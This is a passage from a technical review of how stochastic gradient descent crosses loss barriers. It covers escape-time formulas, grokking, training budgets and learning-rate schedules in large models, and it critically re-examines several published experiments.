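with f evaluated on the same minibatch. This is ordinary SGD on the original loss with learning rate ηk. A run with sharpness k and learning rate η therefore takes exactly as many steps to escape as a run with sharpness 1 and learning rate ηk, provided that the boundary stretches with the parameters. The straight line against 1/k repeats the straight line against 1/η, and it would do so for any loss and any kind of minibatch noise.

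Stretching the parameters also multiplies the variance of the gradient error by k, so the noise in this comparison is proportional to the curvature by construction. Two minima of the same network can differ in shape as well as scale, and the noise does not necessarily change in proportion to the curvature between them.

Xie and colleagues compared this with gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of fixed strength, where the escape rate was only proportional to k. The same substitution explains this result, because with fixed noise, stretching leaves the temperature unchanged and only speeds up the motion by a factor of k.

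### Waiting for the loss to double

Mori and colleagues thought it too difficult to identify the moment when a network crosses a barrier. They timed how long the loss took to rise to c times its value at the minimum, and treated that threshold as if it were a pass. Their formula then predicts a wait proportional to

c^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where h is the curvature along the escape direction and n the number of large Hessian eigenvalues.

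The first test was linear regression with random inputs and unrelated random targets. The loss is again a single bowl, with every curvature close to 1. At B = 1 and η = 0.1, the predicted power is 10.5 for one parameter and falls by 0.5 for each additional parameter. Averages over 100 runs followed the predicted lines, including the dependence on the number of parameters, which earlier formulas lacked. The long-run distribution of the parameter also had the predicted form, except for a slight departure at η = 1, where the steps are too large for the diffusion model. These results support the noise model, C = 2LH/B, in a simple setting with few other sources of error.

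Mori and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units, about 7,900 parameters in total, to tell even from odd handwritten digits under squared loss. After 100,000 steps, the loss had settled near 0.035. They then switched to B = 10, tried several learning rates, and again averaged 100 runs for each threshold. The escape times followed power laws in c. For h, the researchers used the largest Hessian eigenvalue, 95.6. They estimated n at roughly 10 from the spectrum and chose n = 9 because it fitted best.

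That choice shifts the predicted power by the same amount at every learning rate, so it cannot produce the agreement across learning rates, which depends on h. The data can also distinguish the two noise models, because they predict very different waiting times. At η = 0.01, doubling the loss from 0.035 to 0.07 is a climb of only 0.035, so the exponential factor in the waiting time would be about 2 with C = H/B, compared with about 120 with noise proportional to the loss. The data therefore support the formula of Mori and colleagues as a description of how the loss fluctuates for squared loss near a good fit. The formula has not been tested all the way to a saddle, and it might not hold that far because the Hessian's main directions may change along the climb.

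### A network in a deliberate trap

Ersoy and Wiesner timed escapes from known states, using the three-layer linear network described in the first section. The network took about 5,500 passes to leave a state in which it had learned one of two features, compared with about 10 from a random start. When they trapped a network before it had learned either feature, it took more than 7,000 passes to learn the first and more than 10,000 to learn both.

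To test the exponential law, they kept B at 64 and timed escapes from the one-feature trap at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the mean escape time against B/η had an R² of 0.991. At these learning rates, any simple power law, such as an escape time proportional to 1/η, would give an R² of 0.91 on the same plot. The data therefore favour an exponential, although five points are limited evidence.

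According to Kramers' formula, the slope of that line gives the barrier height. Ersoy and Wiesner obtain 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope but only 0.003 from the loss function, a fifty-fold disagreement. Much of it appears to be an error in arithmetic. For a feature of strength 0.8, their penalised loss is

E(q) = ½(q − 0.8)² + (3β/2) q^(2/3),

where q is the amount of the feature that the network has learned and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. At β = 0.32 this rises from 0.320 at q = 0 to 0.348 near q = 0.093 and then falls. The barrier is thus about 0.028, and the remaining disagreement is a factor of about five.

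### A constant prefactor cannot change the slope

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the whole gap to the many curvatures in the Eyring-Kramers prefactor. If A is the prefactor, then

log τ = log A + ΔL/T.

On a plot of log τ against 1/T, the prefactor A sets the height of the line and the barrier ΔL sets its slope. Folding the prefactor into an "effective barrier" adds a correction proportional to T to ΔL. Dividing that correction by T gives a constant, so it cannot change the slope, however many directions contribute to it.

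The correction also has the wrong sign. They argue that the saddle point is much less curved than the minimum in the directions perpendicular to the escape path. This would shorten the escape time under the Eyring-Kramers formula.

A prefactor that varies with temperature could change the slope. A factor of T^(−p), for example, would make the slope ΔL + pT at temperature T. Linear networks have flat directions that might produce such a factor, because rotating one layer's outputs and undoing the rotation in the next layer doesn't change the loss. But flat directions at the pass could cancel the effect. Ersoy and Wiesner do not use this argument.

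Their estimate of the temperature T may also have caused the disagreement. The experiment controls η/B, but converting the slope into a barrier height also requires the noise strength. They took this from the trace of the gradient covariance, which is the total variance over all 170 directions, but escape depends on the variance along the escape route. They do not say whether they divided the total among the directions. If they did not, and the noise were equally strong in every direction, both T and the fitted barrier would be 170 times too large. An overestimate by a factor of five would be enough to explain the disagreement.

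### Did noise end the plateau?

The long plateau and the straight line are hard to reconcile. The plateau run used a learning rate of 0.08, which is 160 times the smallest rate in the sweep. If both experiments had the same barrier, ΔL/T was 160 times larger at the smallest rate, and the network still escaped there. Even a wait of a billion passes requires an exponent of only about 21, so the exponent at 0.08 could have been at most about 0.13, which is too low to trap a run. The two experiments may have used different penalties, since Ersoy and Wiesner give β as 0.32 in their text and 0.03 in the caption of the plateau plot.

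At β = 0.32, they describe the state with both features as the global minimum, but by their formula its loss is about 0.02 higher than the trapped state's. Learning the second feature lowers the penalised loss only when β is below about 0.3.

It is also unclear how minibatch noise could start the escape. When the network is exactly in the one-feature state, each layer passes on a single combination of its inputs. The gradient for any layer contains the other layers' weights as factors, so no training example can introduce a second combination. A network that starts exactly in this state therefore never learns a second feature, whichever minibatches SGD draws. An escape has to grow from small weights left over from earlier training, and the noise acting on them is weak because they are small.

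Leftover weights can also cause a long plateau without any noise. In the run that most resembled ordinary learning curves, Ersoy and Wiesner used 25 training examples and a batch size of 64. Unless the batches repeated examples, each one contained the whole training set and there was no minibatch noise. The network still left its plateau after about 1,500 passes. Gradient descent without noise would take about this long if each of the three layers started with a leftover weight of roughly 0.01 for the second feature, because each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two.

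A full-batch run from the checkpoint used in the 5,500-pass experiment would show how much of that delay depended on noise. Without that run, the experiment shows that the starting point can delay learning several hundredfold, but not that SGD crossed a barrier by chance.

### Grokking as a possible case of escape

Ersoy and Wiesner propose noisy escape as an explanation for grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples. The usual demonstration is modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when x + y is divided by 97. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small transformer quickly reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the sums it has seen, while its accuracy on other sums stays very low. After much more training, its accuracy on the other sums rises abruptly to nearly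 100%.

The delay could be a wait for a rare crossing or a slow drift across a nearly flat region that ends at a steep slope. If it is a crossing, the logarithm of the delay should be proportional to B/η. If it is a drift, the delay should be inversely proportional to the drift speed and should occur even without noise.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 using the whole training set at every step, so there was no minibatch noise and the temperature in the escape formulas was zero. The network memorised its examples in about 250 steps and still grokked, after 8,900 steps at the standard setting. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, controlled the delay.

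| Weight decay | Mean steps to grokking, three runs | Yang's power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 |

The fitted delay is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. Yang reports that the fit is within about 10% everywhere, but it is 26% too low at a decay of 0.2. A curve in which the delay falls exponentially with weight decay fits clearly worse. That curve corresponds only to the version of Kramers' law in which the barrier shrinks in proportion to the decay, so its poor fit does not rule out the others. The absence of minibatch noise is the stronger objection to explaining the delay as an escape.

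Three runs without weight decay did not grok within 50,000 steps. Yang takes this as evidence that the plateau lasts indefinitely without decay, but the runs were too short to show that, because even runs with a decay of 0.1 or 0.2 would on average take more than 50,000 steps to grok.

### Other measurements of the delay

Several other groups find power laws, but with different exponents. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay inversely proportional to weight decay. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the measured time to grokking from 12,700 to 2,100, which is sixfold rather than the predicted tenfold. None of the ten runs grokked at a decay of 0.01 or 5.0. At 5.0, the penalty was apparently too strong for the network to learn the task.

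*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. It tests the underlying exponential relaxation and reports a median R² of 0.97, but only for 39 training runs that were selected because their R² was above 0.9. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits 297 runs and finds exponents of −0.64 for weight decay and −0.50 for learning rate, with much more scatter (R² = 0.73).

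The power of −0.50 means that halving the learning rate lengthens the delay by about 40%. This is a much weaker dependence than in Kramers' formula, where halving the learning rate squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 1,000 would become a million.

Taeyoung Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) shows how a drift can produce the delay. In an overparameterised linear model, some changes to the weights do not affect any training prediction. The training data cannot correct errors in those directions, so only weight decay removes them, at a rate set by the learning rate times the weight decay. Performance on new examples improves as these errors shrink. Kim solves this exactly for full-batch training and finds that the measured delay in modular addition follows the same scaling.

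*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Xu et al., 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss in ridge regression is convex and has no barrier between minima, so a long plateau followed by a late improvement is not by itself evidence of a barrier.

### Looking for the barrier directly

Noise can also delay a transition even when there is no hill in the loss. If the route passes through a narrow region of parameter space, a run that moves randomly will seldom find it. Physicists call this an entropy barrier, where entropy is the logarithm of the available volume. Rubin and colleagues interpreted grokking as crossing a barrier in free energy, which combines loss and entropy. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, later modeled it as Brownian motion governed by free energy.

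Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy for one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67. Their sampling method pushes the network away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy that it has already visited, until it visits all combinations about equally often. The strength of the push needed at each combination gives its volume. For simple addition, this took 60 million updates and about 6,000 GPU-hours.

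An entropy barrier would appear as a band of small volume between the memorising and the generalising networks. Zhang and colleagues found no such band in either of the two tasks that showed grokking, and no rise in training loss between the two kinds of network. At a low training loss, the generalising networks also occupied far more volume than the memorising ones. They conclude that memorisation is not a metastable state and compare it to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into order and then relaxes very slowly.

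This is good evidence against a large barrier, but two networks with the same loss and test accuracy can lie in separate valleys. A map with only those two coordinates adds the valleys' volumes together and cannot show whether a path connects them. Zhang and colleagues also studied only one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, and suggest that Rubin's group may have reached a different result because it used a different architecture and data.

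For grokking on modular arithmetic, the evidence favours drift over escape as the cause of the delay. The full-batch results show that minibatch noise isn't necessary, and the delay depends far too weakly on the learning rate to fit Kramers' law. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that "grokking" may refer to several mechanisms. They propose measuring whether the logarithm of the delay is linear in B/η on the standard tasks, which would settle whether the delay is due to drift or escape in any case where noise does play a part.

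### A simulation of continual learning

Researchers also use Kramers' formula to model continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks. One way to stop the network from forgetting old tasks is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered for them. Gunn Kim (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, assumes each task raises the barrier to new learning by the same amount. The escape rate then falls exponentially with the number of tasks.

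The evidence is a simulation of a single variable in a double well with a barrier of 1. At fixed temperatures between 0.22 and 0.50, the simulated rates were 0.81 to 1.30 times those of Kramers' formula. The formula is therefore fairly accurate even at ΔL/T between 2 and 4.5, below the value of 6 that Xie and colleagues recommend. Kim built the rising barrier into the simulation, so it does not test the assumption about tasks. Kim also notes that a quadratic penalty creates no barrier when the new task's loss is quadratic, because their sum has only one minimum. No one has checked the predicted exponential slowdown in a real network.

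### Experiments can time only short waits

A run that has not escaped by the end of an experiment has no measured escape time. Suppose the mean escape time is a million steps and each run stops after 100,000. About 10 runs in 100 will escape, after 49,000 steps on average, so a mean over those runs alone is about twenty times too small. For exponentially distributed escape times, the correct estimate is the total number of steps in all 100 runs divided by the number of escapes.

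*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* includes only the 297 runs that grokked. Slow runs are most common at weak decay, and leaving them out makes the delay look less sensitive to decay than it is. This may be one reason the power of −0.64 is so much smaller in size than Yang's −1.23. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) documents a related mistake. Keeping a network's weights large delayed grokking by an amount that followed a regular law, but within a fixed number of steps it seemed to prevent grokking.

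The same limit restricts which predictions researchers can test. The waits timed by Xie and colleagues differ by a factor of at most 2,000, or a change of 7.6 in the exponent. In the previous section's worked example, even the shorter of the two estimated waits was about 8 × 10¹¹ steps, so researchers couldn't time escapes directly to decide between the formulas. Direct timing works only for low barriers or strong noise, and so far researchers have tried it only in networks with at most a few thousand parameters, usually with a boundary or trap they created themselves.

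## How high a barrier can be crossed within a training budget?

A training run can afford a fixed number of steps, N, so the practical question is which barriers it can cross in that time. The escape formula answers this when solved for the barrier. If A is the prefactor in units of t, the mean wait is (A/η) exp(ΔL/T) steps. Setting this equal to N gives

ΔL ≈ T ln(Nη/A).

A run will probably cross barriers lower than the one whose mean escape time equals the training budget, and probably fail to cross higher ones. In the double well at η = 0.05, T is 0.025 and A is 4.44, so for a budget of a million steps that barrier is 9.3T, or 0.23. The double well's barrier is slightly higher, at 0.25, and takes two million steps to cross on average.

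### Extra steps add little

The reachable barrier is proportional to the temperature T but grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so taking ten times as many steps raises it by 2.3T. Making the batch ten times larger cuts both T and the reachable barrier to a tenth. The table keeps η = 0.05 and the curvatures of the double well.

| Steps N | Reachable ΔL/T | Reachable ΔL | Reachable ΔL with a batch ten times larger |
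|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.7 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 10⁵ | 7.0 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 10⁶ | 9.3 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 10⁷ | 11.6 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 10⁹ | 16.2 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| 10¹² | 23.1 | 0.58 | 0.058 |

After the increase in batch size, SGD would need about 3 × 10⁴² steps to regain a reach of 0.23. If the amount of data is fixed, the larger batch also cuts the number of steps to a tenth, and the reach falls to 0.018.

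Doubling the learning rate at N = 10⁶ raises the reachable barrier from 0.23 to 0.50. Achieving the same increase at the original learning rate would take 45,000 times as many steps. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size leaves T and the total time Nη unchanged for a fixed amount of data, so the reachable barrier stays the same, at least until the steps become too large for the diffusion model to apply.

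Minibatch noise can greatly lower the highest barrier that SGD can cross within the budget. In the worked example from the section on minibatch noise, B = 128, η = 0.1, the loss at the minimum is 0.1, and the curvatures are 10 and −10. In a million steps, SGD can climb 0.047 by the formula of Xie and colleagues, but only 0.011 by that of Mori and colleagues. By the second formula, the loss at the pass can be at most 11% above the loss at the minimum, however low that is, so the highest barrier SGD can cross shrinks as the fit improves. A million times more steps would raise the limit only to 24%.

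The prefactor A is the least reliable part of the estimate. Each tenfold increase in A lowers the highest barrier that SGD can cross within the budget by 2.3T, and in a model with very many parameters, A could be wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

### The chance of leaving by step N

Under weak noise the waiting time is exponentially distributed, as the first section reported. The reason is that a run that has not escaped soon forgets where it was (within a few hundred steps in the double well at η = 0.05), so its chance of leaving in the next stretch stays the same. The chance of having left by step N is therefore

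1 − exp(−N/τ),

with τ in steps. Ibayashi and Imaizumi derive their mean exit time by dividing training into windows. Each window allows time for the run to return close to the minimum and then climb out, and they bound the chance that both happen. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same exponential distribution for weak heavy-tailed noise, although the mean is then very different.

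By the mean escape time τ, 63% of runs have escaped. It takes 3τ steps for 95% to escape, while 5% escape within τ/20. For a fixed number of steps, the barriers that give a 95% and a 5% chance of escape differ by about 4T. In the example, a million-step run has a 95% chance of crossing a barrier of 0.21 and a 5% chance of crossing one of 0.31. For barriers well above that range, the chance of escape in N steps is close to N/τ, which falls quickly toward zero as the barrier rises. For the double well at η = 0.02, it is about 6 in 100 million for a million-step run.

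This distribution describes how long runs that have settled in one valley take to leave it. A run that starts near a pass may cross it at once. The time to reach the lowest minimum can also follow a different distribution. In the simulation by Azizian and colleagues, the times for runs that went there directly and for runs that fell into a deeper trap formed separate clusters.

### Many short runs or one long one

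If M independent runs start in the same valley, the chance that at least one leaves by step N is

1 − exp(−MN/τ).

M runs of N steps each are as likely to produce one crossing as a single run of MN steps, and they finish sooner if there is enough hardware to run them in parallel. Compared with one run of N steps, they raise the reachable barrier by only T ln M, which is 4.6T for a hundred runs.

When the route has two barriers in a row, one long run is more likely to cross both than several short runs with the same total number of steps. Suppose each crossing takes τ steps on average and N is much smaller than τ. A run of N steps makes both crossings with probability about (N/τ)²/2. The chance that at least one of M such runs does so is about M times as large, while for a single run of MN steps it is about M² times as large, as long as MN is still well below τ.

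Starting the runs from different random points also helps, because a run may then reach a good valley without crossing a barrier. If 1% of starting points lead downhill to a good valley, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, find a larger benefit when the temperature is free to change. Their method runs M diffusions, keeps the lowest point that any of them visits, and descends from there without noise. Let E be the height of the dominant barrier, and suppose that descent from any point within g of the lowest loss leads to the global minimum. Once a run has settled at a low temperature T, the chance that it is outside that safe region is roughly exp(−g/T). All M runs fail with probability exp(−Mg/T). For a tolerated failure probability δ, the temperature can therefore be

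T = Mg/log(1/δ),

which is M times higher than for a single run. Since the time needed to settle is about exp(E/T), the total work of exploration is roughly

M exp(E log(1/δ)/(gM)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and E = 2g, one run needs about 10¹² units of time, while two runs need about 2 million in total. The saving comes from using a higher temperature, which is possible with two runs because only one has to succeed. Adding runs can't keep reducing the total time indefinitely, because the approximation requires the number of runs, M, to be much smaller than log(1/δ), which is about 14 here.

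Kontoyiannis and Meyn also warn that the formula leaves out factors that grow with dimension. At a fixed temperature in d dimensions, the gap between the best of M samples and the lowest loss shrinks only as M^(−2/d). In 1,000 dimensions, halving that gap by sampling alone would take 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many samples.

### How many steps large training runs take

Developers of language models usually report training data in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. Dividing the total by the number of tokens in each batch gives the number of training steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens at a fixed batch size of 100.6 million, which is about 447,000 steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two earlier models, Flash and Pro, whose batches grew during training, so dividing their token totals by the maximum batch size gives a minimum number of steps. *Data Darwinism Part I*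 (2026) reports the number of steps directly for a model with 3 billion parameters.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) collects the schedules of other large models, including Kimi K2 from 2025. At a much smaller scale, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 30 million parameters on one sequence of 512 tokens at a time.

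| Run | Tokens | Tokens per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 447,000 |
| Flash, in *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | at least 424,000 |
| Pro, in *DeepSeek-V4* | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |
| 3-billion model, *Data Darwinism Part I* | 4 trillion | 4 to 17 million | 310,000 |
| Kimi K2, in Li, Bu and Xu | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 231,000 |
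| 30-million model, Marek and colleagues | 600 million | 512 | 1.2 million |

These budgets differ by a factor of 75,000 in data but only about fivefold in steps. Plain SGD in the double well at η = 0.05 would cross barriers of up to 7.9T with the fewest steps and up to 9.5T with the most.

The number of training steps has also grown less than the amount of data. GPT-3, in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens with a final batch of 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* used 150 times as many tokens but only four or five times as many steps, because the batch was 31 times larger. The extra steps raise the highest reachable barrier by about 1.5T, but for SGD at a fixed learning rate, the larger batch would cut T 31-fold.

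The large models were not trained with plain SGD, however. Both DeepSeek documents report training with the optimisers Muon and AdamW, and Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size. Muon transforms a running average of the gradients so that the step size hardly depends on the gradient size.

Dividing by the gradient size makes the temperature less sensitive to batch size, according to a rough calculation. If noise dominates the minibatch gradient, the gradient's typical size is σ, so the optimiser behaves like SGD with learning rate η/σ. Substituting this into T = ησ²/2 gives T = ησ/2, which is proportional to η/√B. A batch ten times larger then lowers the reachable barrier by a factor of about three, compared with ten for plain SGD. The calculation treats each parameter separately and ignores momentum, so it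 is only a guide for AdamW and less reliable for Muon.

The run by Marek and colleagues is closer to the theory. They used SGD without momentum, which at a batch size of one reached about the same loss as the more elaborate optimisers.

### Exits stop soon after the learning rate falls

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go. If it changes slowly enough for the run to stay settled in its valley, the chance of leaving by step N is 1 − e^(−Λ), where

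Λ = Σ (ηₖ/A) exp(−ΔL/Tₖ)

adds up the escape rates at every step k. Since Tₖ falls with ηₖ, the later terms shrink very quickly. For a barrier of 10T at the peak learning rate, a 20% cut in the rate makes escape 15 times rarer.

A common schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If the decay spans the whole run, the chance of crossing that barrier is the same as in a run at the peak rate with 17% as many steps, and 98% of Λ comes from the first 30% of training. Lower barriers stay crossable for longer, so the deepest valleys become inescapable first and shallower ones later.

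*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* kept its peak learning rate for about 278,000 steps, lowered it tenfold over the next 119,000 and held it there for the last 50,000. If the temperature was proportional to the learning rate, the 169,000 steps after the peak would add only 7% to Λ for a barrier 10 times the peak temperature.

*Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling exits as single large jumps under heavy-tailed noise, with a learning rate proportional to t^(γ−1). Faster decay (smaller γ) lengthens the mean escape time, which becomes infinite as the noise approaches a Gaussian and γ approaches zero.

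Increasing the batch size B also lowers the temperature T. The model in *Data Darwinism Part I* had a constant learning rate after warm-up, but its batch size quadrupled, which for plain SGD would cut T to a quarter. Li, Bu and Xu compared raising B with lowering the learning rate η in a language model with 600 million parameters. They trained nine pairs of runs for 10,000 steps, and in each pair η fell in one run and B rose in the other. The two runs used the same total number of tokens and had the same ratio η/B at every step. The run with the falling learning rate ended with the lower loss in every pair, by 0.017 to 0.743.

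They conclude that η/B does not determine the course of training. This is right, but it doesn't contradict the diffusion model, because the paired runs covered different amounts of the diffusion's time t. For the cosine schedule, the constant learning rate had to be about 0.32 of the peak to match the number of tokens, while the falling learning rate averaged 0.55 of the peak. The runs also used AdamW, so the same η/B need not mean the same temperature.

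### How slowly annealing has to cool

Simulated annealing, as described earlier, finds the global minimum if the temperature falls slowly enough, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of time. The sum Λ shows where the limit lies. If Tₖ = c/ln k, then

exp(−ΔL/Tₖ) = k^(−ΔL/c).

If c is at least ΔL, the sum of these terms over all k is infinite and the run is certain to escape. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the run may stay in the valley forever. The factor ηₖ in Λ doesn't change this condition if it falls in proportion to Tₖ.

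In 1988 Hajek proved a condition of this kind for searches over a finite number of states. Kontoyiannis and Meyn credit Hajek with identifying the critical quantity, the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. For continuous losses, *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) describes this quantity as the largest hill between a local minimum and the global one. According to *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021), Holley, Kusuoka and Stroock first proved that the Langevin diffusion converges when logarithmic cooling is slow enough and fails to converge when it is faster. The kinetic annealing paper proves similar results for a diffusion with momentum.

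Up to the prefactor, the annealing condition is the budget inequality applied at every step. SGD can cross a barrier of height ΔL by step k if ΔL < Tₖ ln k, or equivalently if Tₖ > ΔL/ln k.

No large training run cools as slowly as a logarithmic schedule. Over the 119,000 steps in which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cut its learning rate by 90%, a logarithmic schedule would have lowered the temperature by less than 3%. Lowering it by 90% from the same starting step would have taken until about step 10⁵⁴. Li, Bu and Xu list a hundredfold cut in learning rate for Llama 3 405B, over a schedule of 1.2 million steps.

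The constant c is also hard to choose. *On the Generalised Langevin Equation for Simulated Annealing* (2020) shows that convergence is slow at both extremes, because a small c leaves too little noise to cross barriers and a large c keeps the parameters away from the minimum for too long. The depth of the worst trap in a network is unknown, so practitioners could not set c correctly even if they had the time. They use decay only to reduce the noise around whichever low point the run has reached.

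### What theorems say about runs of finite length

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, study how quickly the diffusion settles into its long-run distribution. They split the expected excess loss into a part that remains for as long as the noise does, at most proportional to η, and a part that decays as e^(−λt). For a loss with several valleys and gradient noise of variance 1, the rate λ is proportional to

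exp(−2H/η)

when η is small, where H is the barrier that controls the slowest transition. This is Kramers' factor again, since T = η/2. For a strongly convex loss, λ does not depend on η at all.

One example illustrates the difference with a barrier of height H = 0.05 and a simplified formula for the loss. The loss levels off after about 250 steps at η = 0.1 and after 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ steps at η = 0.001. In a convex problem, the same change in learning rate would multiply the number of steps by only about 100. But at η = 0.1 the barrier is only as high as T, so that run was never trapped.

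Shi and colleagues use this result to explain why it helps to start with a large learning rate and then lower it. They argue that it helps because training at the smaller rate then begins from a distribution already close to the long-run distribution for that rate. This explanation holds only if the large-rate phase lasts long enough to cross the important barriers. Shi and colleagues also show an image network whose training error drops each time the learning rate is lowered. Such drops would also occur within a single valley, because less noise keeps the parameters closer to the minimum.

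Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, ask how low the noise temperature must be for a run to stay near a minimum for a given time. They analyse gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step, and prove that with high probability at least one of two things happens: the run moves away from the minimum within a short recurrence time, or it comes close and stays there until a much later escape time. The recurrence time grows only as the logarithm of the required closeness and does not depend on the number of parameters d.

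The loss at the edge of the neighbourhood is about ε²/2 above the minimum. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, staying inside for time t requires a temperature below ε²/(d + log t). A stay ten times as long therefore needs only slightly less noise, as in the budget inequality. The term d appears because small fluctuations in many directions add up. But the theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t, so it guarantees an exponentially long stay only for exponentially small steps.

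*Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, by Dudukalov and colleagues, shows that SGD run in discrete steps in one dimension ends close to the minimum of its starting basin with probability tending to one as the learning rate η goes to zero. This holds if the run starts away from the basin's edges and the number of steps N is much larger than 1/η but much smaller than 1/η². The errors must be independent and have finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian.

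Descent takes about 1/η steps to cover a fixed distance, which explains the lower limit. The upper limit comes from how the noise accumulates. N independent errors, each multiplied by η, add up to a displacement of about ησ√N. When N is far below 1/η², this displacement is close to zero, so the noise cannot carry the run over a pass even if no slope opposes it.

For η = 0.001, the window runs from 1,000 to a million steps, but both limits depend on the scale of the problem. If the pass is a distance w from the minimum, the upper limit is better taken as (w/(ησ))² steps. In the double well at η = 0.05, that is 400 steps, while the mean escape time is 2 million, so Gaussian noise keeps SGD in its first basin far longer than the theorem guarantees. Finite variance alone can't guarantee much more, because an error distribution with tails barely light enough for finite variance could make a run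 escape soon after 1/η² steps.

### Do large batches trap SGD?

In 2017 Keskar and colleagues proposed that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima and that such minima generalise worse. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) attributes the tendency towards sharp minima to trapping, as Xie and colleagues later did, but it assumes equal noise in every direction. Under that assumption, sharpness does little to shorten the escape time, so a large-batch run may stay in the first sharp minimum it enters. Given unlimited time, SGD would favour the flatter of two equally deep minima at any batch size, but the paper notes that this can take time exponential in the number of parameters.

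In the double well at η = 0.05, SGD has a 40% chance of escaping within a million steps. Doubling the batch size while processing the same amount of data leaves 500,000 steps and cuts the chance to about 1 in 86,000. Doubling the learning rate as well restores it to 40%. The trapping argument therefore applies to large batches only when the learning rate is not raised in proportion.

The paper's experiments support the dependence on η/B better than they support trapping. In small networks trained on handwritten digits for 180 passes through the data, the norm of the Hessian fell faster at larger ratios of η to B, and runs with the same ratio behaved alike. But curvature can also fall as a run moves along a single valley, and the experiments included no test for a barrier. The smallest test loss late in training came from a smaller ratio, which fits poorly with the view that faster escape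 leads to better generalisation.

The main reply to the trapping argument is that being unable to cross between valleys does not raise the final loss if all the valleys that training is likely to enter reach equally low loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves something close to this for tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. If the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global, and every other non-optimal point has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Such a network can still be very slow to train because the loss is extremely flat around some of its saddles, and adding noise to cross barriers would not fix that.

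Large batches can also do badly because they leave too few steps. Marek and colleagues gave every batch size the same 600 million tokens, and all the optimisers did best with the smallest batches. At the largest batch size, 4,096 sequences, the run had only about 286 steps. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches are harder to use because they need larger steps, and a larger step relies on the gradient at one point to predict the loss much further away. They also think language-model training normally stops far from convergence. If so, a run may end before it has settled in any valley.

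## Do real networks have barriers that SGD would need to cross?

A barrier matters to SGD only if it separates a run from a lower loss and no easier route leads around it. Researchers can't be certain of finding the path with the lowest barrier in a network with millions of parameters, so they measure the loss along particular paths. SGD may never find a low path that they identify, and there may be an easier route around a barrier that they measure.

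### The straight line from start to finish

Fear of poor local minima shaped much early work on training neural networks. To check for such minima, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, trained a network from random weights θ₀ to a solution θ₁. They then computed the loss over all the training data at points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α running from 0 to 1.

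For fully connected networks reading handwritten digits, the loss fell along this line in a smooth, nearly convex curve, even at a resolution of 200 points. A recurrent network trained on text gave a similar curve. Two of the seven models were exceptions. An image network had a wide but low barrier close to its starting point. A generative model had a second minimum with high loss on the line, but the training run had passed well to one side of it.

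The line shows that an easy route to θ₁ existed, but drawing it requires already knowing θ₁. It also doesn't show whether θ₁ is a good solution. In the two-valley loss of the first section, a run from x = −0.5 to the western floor at x = −1 has a smooth downhill profile but still ends up trapped in the worse valley. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only networks that perform well.

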